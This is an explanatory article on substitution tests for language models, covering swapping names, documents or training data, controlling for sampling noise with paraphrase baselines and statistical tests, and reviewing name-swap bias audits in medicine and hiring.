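# Substitution tests for whether a model's output depends on a specific source

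## What is a substitution test, and what does it compare?

A substitution test checks whether an AI model's output depends on one particular source. The source may be a name, a person, a document, or a document's named author. The tester replaces it with another, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs. Researchers use these tests to look for bias against groups of people, to check whether a chatbot's answer is based on the document supplied with the question, and to study what a model has retained from its training. Similar comparisons are made in disputes over artists' styles and voices. The method is older than language models and comes from correspondence studies, in which social scientists sent employers matching job applications under different names.

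Suppose the head of a laboratory asks a chatbot for a reference letter for a chemist named Marta Olsen and supplies three facts: four years in the laboratory, two published papers, and a record of finishing projects on time. The head then sends the same request with "Marta" changed to "Peter". The two requests form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the source under test. Only Peter's letter contains the word "brilliant". *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) compared reference letters that the language models ChatGPT and Alpaca wrote for candidates with men's and women's names, and reported significant gender bias.

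A single pair of letters proves little, because a language model can give two different answers to the same request.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, the training data, by adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) until it predicts well. The model handles text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*.

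After training, a user sends the model a prompt, which contains a request and any accompanying material, such as a CV, a news article or a set of search results. A text can therefore reach a model through the training data or through the prompt. The model has the exact text of a document in the prompt available while it generates its answer, whereas a document in the training data can affect the answer only through how it changed the weights.

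A model writes an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical, but often they aren't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers traced the variation to rounding, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order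 is affected by how many requests the server processes in a batch, which depends on how many other people are using it. When the engineers changed the software so that batch size no longer had this effect, all 1,000 texts were the same.

Variation between runs of the same input is called sampling noise, and it alone could explain the difference between the two letters. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running the same input again might produce the change the tester is looking for, so they frame the question in terms of probabilities.

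### Dependence as a difference between two distributions

So the head of the laboratory sends each request 100 times. Say that "brilliant" appears in 20 of Marta's letters and in 35 of Peter's. The output depends on the source if

P(output | source A) ≠ P(output | source B)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Source A" is the input with the original source, in this case the request that names Marta. "Source B" is the same input with the source replaced or removed, as when a tester deletes a document. "Output" is any text the model might produce. Each side of the expression is a distribution, which lists all possible outputs with the probability of each. The output depends on the source if the two distributions differ anywhere. The tester can also compare a single feature of the text. For the feature "contains the word brilliant", the estimated probabilities are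 0.20 and 0.35. Whether a gap of that size could be due to chance is a separate statistical question.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, also frame the comparison as a choice between two hypotheses: the distributions are identical, or they are not. They explain that the full lists are too long to compare, because a model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible texts of length L. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens. Testers therefore have to draw samples and compare them on a chosen measure, such as similarity of meaning. A null result applies only to that measure. Rauba and colleagues note that when their test finds no difference, there is no detectable shift in meaning, but the wording may still have changed.

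The result of a substitution test can depend on what the tester measures. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and the same prompt without "horrible" another 100 times. A second program scored each story for positive or negative feeling. Both prompts produced positive and negative stories, but removing "horrible" raised the average score from below zero to above it, so by that measure the word made the difference. A tester who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have judged otherwise, because the prompt without "horrible" still produced a good number of them. Recording only the model's final answer can also hide a change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85 but which remains the most likely answer.

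The subject of a letter might also ask whether that particular letter would have been different under another name. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a different prompt might have produced, one should run the model on that prompt enough times to estimate the distribution of outputs. On this view, the original letter carries no information about the one that would have replaced it. Other researchers prefer a method that reuses the randomness of the original run, which favours alternative outputs close to the actual one. Beckers grants that this is useful for some purposes, but it requires control over the sampling procedure, which the most popular commercial models do not offer. An outsider can therefore show that letters for Marta contain "brilliant" less often, but this does not show that one particular letter lost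 the word because of her name.

### Where the substitution can take place

A tester can make the swap in four places, and each calls for a different kind of access.

| What the tester replaces | What the comparison can show | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the prompt | Whether the output responds to that name | Anyone who can send the model prompts |
| A document in the prompt, or its source label | Whether the output uses the document, or responds to its stated author | Anyone who controls the prompt; token probabilities make the test more precise |
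| A text in the training data | Whether the model would behave differently without that text | Only someone able to retrain the model |
| The person set beside a finished output | Whether the output resembles this person more than it resembles others | Anyone with the output and comparable material from other people |

A source label is the author, outlet or institution named as the source of a text. If the head of the laboratory attaches a letter from Marta's previous employer, one swap replaces the letter, and a second keeps its wording but changes the letterhead from a famous university to an obscure one.

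The 2026 paper *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses "black-box access" to mean sending prompts and reading the answers. It distinguishes this from grey-box access, which exposes limited parts of the model's workings, and white-box access, which exposes the internals in full. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model computed for its tokens. A tester can use these to estimate a distribution directly. For a yes-or-no question, this may take one run, while counting answers would take a hundred.

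Outsiders often cannot get log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, returned any, and those covered just the five to 20 most likely tokens. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes access to log-probabilities from leading proprietary models as shrinking. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned up to 20 per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. Outsiders testing these models will therefore mostly have to count samples instead.

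Swapping a text in the training data is much harder. The test then compares two models, one trained with the text and one without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define this comparison precisely with an imaginary coin toss. The developer collects all the data, including the disputed text, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove that text before training. An outsider has no way to find out what a large commercial model would have done if trained without the text, because the training set is usually secret and training a second model would cost too much even if it were not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever see training data.

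Researchers who cannot retrain a model can try to infer whether a document was in its training set. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) does this from token probabilities, because a model tends to predict text from its training data better than other text. But a document can be in the training set and make no difference to the output at issue, so this inference does not answer the question a substitution would.

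Comparing a finished output with different people requires no access to the model. In 2024, many listeners thought "Sky", a voice OpenAI had demonstrated for ChatGPT, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses and found Johansson's closer to it than 98% of the others. Nobody reran the model under changed conditions, so the expression above does not apply. The study ranked voices by their resemblance to Sky, and any conclusion about whether Sky depended on Johansson's voice needs further evidence.

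### Three claims that are easy to run together

A successful name swap shows that a model's output responds to a name. It does not by itself show that the output uses a document, or that the developer trained the model on that person's work. Any one of these three claims can be true while the others are false. The distinction matters in practice. When the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued the AI music company Suno in August 2026, they accused it of building a product that responds to a musician's name with a song, a description and a cover image evoking that person. Their complaint contains no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

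If the gap between the 20 letters and the 35 is real, it is evidence that the output depends on the name. It cannot be evidence that anyone trained the model on Marta Olsen's work, because she does not exist. The training data contain many texts about other women and men, and patterns in those texts are enough to produce the gap.

Now suppose Marta Olsen is real and has published two papers. The 200 letters and the explanation for them are the same as before. It would be stronger evidence that the model learned from her papers if, with no document in the prompt, letters under her name mentioned the compound she studied and letters under other names never did. Even then, the model might have learned the link between her name and the compound from a conference programme or a colleague's review. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar problem. Publishing a text influences what other people write,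 so a model can show traces of an article that its developer never included in the training data.

The claim about documents needs its own test. The head of the laboratory attaches Marta's CV, which lists a prize, and the letters mention the prize. The CV supports the statement, but that doesn't show that the model used it. *ContextCite* (2024) separates sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to generate it, and a substitution test checks for the cause. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that support doesn't depend on the model, since the same documents would back up the same sentence if a different model had produced it. So the head removes the prize from the CV and asks for the letters again. If the prize disappears from them, the output depended on the CV, which was in the prompt. This result doesn't show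 whether Marta's papers were in the training data.

If the prize stays in the letters, the result is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the CV, or the fact may also be in its weights, so removing one copy changes nothing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this overlap with 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each question came with three passages from material they had used to further train the model and three from material they had held back. They applied four established methods that score a passage by its effect on the response. The scores could not reliably separate the two kinds of passage, and a passage that supported the answer could score near zero because the model had learned the same information in training.

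Evidence about training has to come from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds: random strings that an author plants in a text, watermarks, and long passages of the text that the model reproduces. The first two work only if the author added them before publishing. If Marta Olsen published her papers without either, only the third is available.

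## How large must a change be before it counts as evidence?

In the reference letter example, the word "brilliant" appears in 20 of Marta's 100 letters and in 35 of Peter's. The name may have caused this gap, but so might sampling noise, which a tester can check for by running the same input repeatedly. The model may also react to any change in the wording of a request, so that replacing "projects" with "assignments" would have moved the count just as far. A tester can check for this with a paraphrase baseline, which means rewording the input without changing its meaning and measuring how much the output changes.

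### Checking for sampling noise

The head of the laboratory can run the first check on the letters already collected. If the name made no difference, it would not matter which letters carried which name. So the head shuffles all 200 letters, deals them into two piles of 100, counts again, and repeats this many times. A gap of 15 or more, in either direction, appears in about 3% of shuffles. This share is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so this gap is significant, but only narrowly.

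Rauba and colleagues extended this kind of shuffling, known as a permutation test, to whole texts, where there may be no single word to count. The tester collects a batch of outputs for each of the two inputs. A second program then scores how similar in meaning the outputs are, both for every pair within the original batch and for every pair that takes one output from each batch. If the swap changed nothing, the two sets of scores should be similar. The program measures the distance between the two sets, repeatedly shuffles the pooled outputs into two new batches, and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. In one trial, the researchers put a role such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. The test detected a change in GPT-4's answers when the role was "comedian", but not for any of four medical roles.

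A tester who tries many swaps needs a stricter threshold, because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25%.

A simpler control is the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the same input is run again. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients before and after swapping each patient's gender and first name. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. For Gemini-3-Flash, it changed in 11.7% of pairs, against a noise floor of 0.4%. Sampling noise cannot explain a difference that large, but some other small edit to the patient's notes might have changed the ratings just as often.

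### Comparing the swap with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues tested this possibility on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, using only questions in which gender was not clinically relevant. They replaced the gendered words in each question with their opposites and gave both versions to an eight-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The flip rate, meaning the share of pairs on which the answer changed, was 14.9%, or about 137 questions. They also had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each original question, and the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, or about 130 questions. The difference of about seven questions is well within chance (p = 0.27). Anyone who saw only the gender-swap result would probably have concluded that the model was biased by gender.

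The result was different for a 70-billion-parameter model in the same experiment. Swapping gender flipped 7.4% of its answers (about 68 questions), while paraphrasing flipped 6.0% (about 55), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model also changed its answers less often overall.

Substitution tests need a paraphrase baseline because every swap also changes the wording of the prompt. Changing a patient's gender, for example, means changing words, so it is a bundled change, an edit that alters other things along with the one under test. (A name conveys more than gender, as a later section explains.) The paraphrase baseline estimates how much the change in wording contributes by itself.

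For a fair comparison, the paraphrase has to edit about the same share of tokens as the swap. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, and reworded the cases by different amounts. The share of answers that flipped rose from 6% when the paraphrase edited 5% of the tokens to 14% when it edited 60%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make almost any swap look harmless. In one of their matched pairs, the swap changes a single token, the patient's sex, and the paraphrase changes "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

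Models differ widely in how they react to rewording, so a baseline measured on one model and task can't be used for another. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), morally irrelevant changes in wording moved the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B chose to break a rule from 0% to 88.7%. The variants at both extremes differed only in the name of a company. By contrast, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that replacing one to five words with synonyms left GPT-5 mini's most common answer unchanged in 148 of 150 cases.

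Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their control is imperfect because a paraphrase can alter meaning. In a medical case, a small change of wording can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Some of the 130 flips may therefore be reasonable responses to a different case, which would make the baseline for the gender swap too high. So they interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from rewording", not as proof that gender has no effect.

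If a gender swap changes a model's answers more often than sampling noise would, the output depends on the gendered words, even if a perfect paraphrase changes the answers just as often. The paraphrase baseline shows whether the model responds to gender more than to wording in general. That distinction matters little to a patient whose diagnosis changes when "he" becomes "she", but a developer needs it to decide whether to correct a bias or to fix a model that is unstable under any edit.

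*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a placebo word as its control, putting "standing" where the tested prompts had "White" or "Black". Averaged over five models, "Black" raised the score on a selection task by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Inserting an extra adjective therefore doesn't account for the effect of "Black". One placebo word is a narrow control, though, and a supposedly neutral edit may carry associations of its own. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) raises the second problem about one of its own controls, which replaces "Harvard" with "Stanford".

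### Three ways to measure a change

Whether a tester finds a change can depend on the measure. Suppose the "yes" in the earlier example, whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, answers the question of whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and the fall occurs when the patient is changed from a man to a woman. A tester who records only the most likely answer will see no change, because it is "yes" both times. But if the model samples its answers, it will refuse referrals to about 50 of every 1,000 men and 150 of every 1,000 women.

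The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. Let P and Q be the two distributions over the possible answers, and let M be their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and the sum is over all possible answers k. In the example, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, so the JSD is 0.021. The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, the JSD would have been 0.71.

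The JSD has no sign. It would also be 0.021 if the model had favoured the woman by the same amount. To find a direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". In the example, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73. For each case i, the regression relates the change in log-odds, Δᵢ, to the direction of the swap, dᵢ:

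Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here dᵢ is +1 when the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 when it turns a woman into a man, and εᵢ is the part of the change in log-odds that the direction doesn't explain. The signed coefficient β is the average change in log-odds associated with a swap towards "woman". If a model reacts to the swapped words haphazardly, the changes cancel and β is close to zero, but even small changes add up if they consistently follow the direction of the swap.

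In simulations with effects of known size, Yang and colleagues found that JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than it raised false alarms. JSD requires token probabilities, which outsiders will often have to estimate from repeated answers.

### Published findings under the new control

Yang and colleagues then returned to several datasets that earlier researchers had used to report bias or sensitivity. The first was MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases. Gourabathina and colleagues, who built it, had concluded that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues gave the cases to two Llama 3.1 models, with eight and 70 billion parameters, and asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as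 laboratory tests. They edited the cases in four ways: swapping gender, removing gender, adding hesitant phrases ("maybe", "I think") and adding expressive language ("really", exclamation marks). They measured each result by flip rate, JSD, KL and two measures of agreement between paired answers. Of the 120 tests against matched paraphrases, five were significant after correction. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

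Even for these five results, the baseline was too low in some cases, because the expressive edits were often so extensive that GPT-5.2 could not produce a paraphrase that changed as much. Yang and colleagues do not expect this mismatch to explain the effect. It hardly affects the gender results, where 196 of the 200 paraphrases matched the size of the swap to within half a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that controlled only for sampling noise. They drew ten answers to every prompt and used a permutation test to compare the answers to the edited and original prompts. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the change exceeded sampling noise. Twelve of those 14 changes did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, including the gender swap on two questions with the larger model. A tester who had only rerun the same inputs would have reported all 14. Part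 of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the two tests using different statistics, and they don't try to separate the causes.

The original study of Q-Pain, a set of 50 medical cases that each ask whether to give the patient pain relief, found racial disparities in GPT-2 Large. Yang and colleagues compared eight groups of patients, defined by race and gender, in all 28 possible pairings. Five pairings differed significantly, and in four of those a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Overall, 18 of the 28 paraphrases had a significant effect. These results are good evidence that GPT-2 reacts to almost any edit, but weaker evidence against racial bias, because two effects can both be significant and still differ in size. A separate regression on men's cases compared race swaps with paraphrases directly and found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or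 in two newer Qwen3 models.

DiscrimEval contains yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an application, with the person's age, race and gender filled in. Tamkin and colleagues published it in 2023 along with evidence of discrimination by Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on the two Llama models and compared 14 variations with a reference person, a 60-year-old white man. The raw effects were substantial. In the larger model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 variations produced significantly more change than a matched paraphrase. This doesn't refute the finding about Claude, which is a different model. The tests also ignored the direction of the changes. If paraphrases raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, they can produce as much total change as a race swap that mostly raises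 them, and the tests would not detect the difference.

Yang and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the many null results meant that the method couldn't detect anything. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases with the smaller Llama model and 96% with the larger, far above the baseline. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046). The larger model showed little effect.

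One gender effect remained clear. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender flipped the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the signed coefficient was about −0.5, with a very small p-value, which means that changing the person's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. For an undecided model, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The models were rarely undecided, however. Their log-odds typically lay 15 or more units from the average, so a half-unit shift almost never changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate for the eight-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, but the JSD and the coefficient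 still were.

The direction of the flips also helps interpret the triage results in *EQUITRIAGE*. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but its flips gave the woman the less urgent rating about as often as the man (0.92 to 1). In DeepSeek-V3.1, flips that gave the woman the less urgent rating outnumbered the opposite kind by 2.15 to 1. General sensitivity to wording could produce Nemotron's near-even split, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's imbalance.

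### Noise floors and shared random draws

A real effect can exist even when the flip rate stays within the noise floor. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits of medical AI agents, gives the arithmetic, which also applies to the letters. Let p = 0.20 be the probability of "brilliant" under Marta's name and q = 0.35 the probability under Peter's. Two random letters for Marta differ in whether they contain the word with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.32. For two of Peter's, the probability is 0.455. The noise floor is the average of these, 0.3875. One letter of each kind differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.41. The excess over the floor is 0.0225, which is exactly (q − p)².

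A gap of 15 percentage points adds just over two points to the flip rate, and a gap of ten points would add only one. If the head of the laboratory measured the floor on Peter's letters alone, the swap would seem to cause fewer disagreements than rerunning the same request. Comparing the 20% and 35% rates directly avoids this problem.

An effect larger than the variation between repeated runs is not necessarily important. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as particular Lithuanian employees, then changed the employee's gender. It divided the average shift in the answers by the spread of the shifts across employees. This ratio averaged 0.17, against a floor of about 0.09 for repeated runs of the same profile, and seven models fell below that floor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest ratio, 0.40, but its answers moved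 by only a tenth of the standard deviation among real employees. The shift was easy to detect because it was very consistent, even though it was small.

Testers can also reduce sampling noise instead of just measuring it. The software that picks each token uses random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, two runs use the same random numbers in the same order. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this to compare models. Two identical models would often give different answers in independent runs, but they give the same answers when they share random numbers. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the method reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The saving depends on how strongly the two results are correlated:

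variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

The same idea applies to swapped prompts. In the best case, every set of random numbers that puts "brilliant" into Marta's letter also puts it into Peter's. The variance of the difference between paired letters would then fall from 0.39 to 0.13, so a third as many letters would give the same precision.

In practice, sharing a seed helps with some models more than others. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changed patients' race and sex in 24 configurations of 17 models and paired the answers by seed where the service allowed it. Sharing a seed reduced the flip rate by about 11% in the typical comparison. It made no difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including every model that reasoned at length before answering.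 The two chains of reasoning probably diverge early, after which the same random numbers apply to different texts.

Pairing runs by seed also makes the ordinary noise floor misleading, because that floor comes from runs with different seeds. When Young and Matthews tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, stating a different race or sex changed the decision to recommend a strong opioid in 5.7% of same-seed pairs, far below the floor of 17.9%. When they compared patients across different seeds as well, the figure was 19.3%. Using the same seed controls only for sampling noise, so testers still need a paraphrase baseline.

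### What a null result can show

Suppose "brilliant" had appeared in 25 of Peter's letters instead of 35. The difference from Marta's 20 would not be significant, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) would run from seven percentage points in Marta's favour to 17 in Peter's. That range includes no effect, but also effects larger than the original 15-point gap. With 100 letters per name, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 17 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

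To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out an equally large difference in the opposite direction. If both succeed, the effect lies inside the margin. In practice, this usually means checking that the 90% confidence interval fits within the margin.

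The pain study shows how much equivalence tests add. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex and a white man with the same symptoms, and none was significant after correction across the whole study. The equivalence tests support a strong conclusion for pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence is weaker for opioids. Only 170 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within five percentage points. In an earlier part of the study, with just six cases, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. They describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

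The conclusion then depends on the margin. Young and Matthews initially allowed one point on the pain scale, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain, and they call this generous for a study of bias. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also derives margins from its data, but claims only that they rule out effects of at least a certain size, not that they establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand what size would be negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tests claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, so it uses a margin declared in advance.

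Showing that two rates differ by less than a small margin takes many samples. Suppose the model really uses "brilliant" in 20% of letters under both names, and the head of the laboratory wants to show that the rates differ by less than five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, the head would need about 1,100 letters for each name.

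## What have name swaps shown about how models treat different groups?

Many name-swap audits of language models copy the design of the correspondence studies that social scientists ran on employers.

### Name swaps on human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented résumés. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s for first names that were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not read as Black. They sent four résumés to most advertisers, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each kind to carry a Black-sounding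 name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could be due to chance.

Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap. The experiment cannot show what employers were thinking, or who would have got the job and at what wage. It also provides little evidence about any particular employer, since 83% of the advertisements led to no callback.

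Kline, Rose and Walters addressed the last problem in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) by applying to the same companies many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming for eight applications to each of 125 entry-level jobs per company. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at most 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

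A language model is easier to test than an employer, because an auditor can show it the same candidate under hundreds of names and get an answer each time. But while Bertrand and Mullainathan could let employers read résumés as they normally would, an auditor usually writes the model's instructions, chooses the information it sees and decides what form its answer should take, and each of these choices can affect the result.

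### The names of chatbot users

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it. They took the first message from real conversations and had a model answer it again under different stored names, chosen to suggest two genders and four racial groups. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, all of which newer models have since replaced. The messages covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

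One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the stored name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley.

To measure such differences across many chats, the researchers had GPT-4o read pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Sampling noise can produce such pairs by accident. If ChatGPT chose engineering half the time for both names, a quarter of all pairs would give Anthony engineering and Ashley education, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate. If p is the probability that Anthony gets engineering and q the probability that Ashley does,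 the net rate is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the net rate is 0.45. Unlike a flip rate, it is zero whenever p and q are equal, however much the answers vary from run to run.

Averaged over tasks, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a fraction of 1%. It was highest for story writing and for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race, but they did find small differences in style. GPT-4o rated the answer to the woman's name as simpler in about 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The average effect can be tiny even when a name greatly changes the answer to an ambiguous request, as in the example of Anthony and Ashley.

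The evidence on race is weaker. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated closely with human ratings (0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Eloundou and colleagues point out that writing style and topics also differ between groups. A name swap keeps the message the same, so it cannot detect whether a model responds to those differences.

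### Hiring decisions

Most name-swap audits of language models concern hiring, which is also the subject of a lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software many large employers use. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs at a Texas school district in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They first had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5 under their real identities. If only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and if a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. The estimates of these gaps were imprecise, and the gaps might have reflected real differences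 in qualifications.

To rule out that explanation, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and other signs of race or gender throughout the résumé and interview transcript. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. The differences were roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or less. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interview, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

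Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Following the design of Kline and colleagues, they created pairs of candidates who differed only in name and matched them to 6,006 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers to 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white-sounding name in 953 of them (b) and the Black-sounding name in 443 (c). The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total, so the gap is 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among employers. McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance of this kind could be due to chance:

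χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. After correction for the number of tests, seven favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and six showed no clear gap. Similarly, for gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

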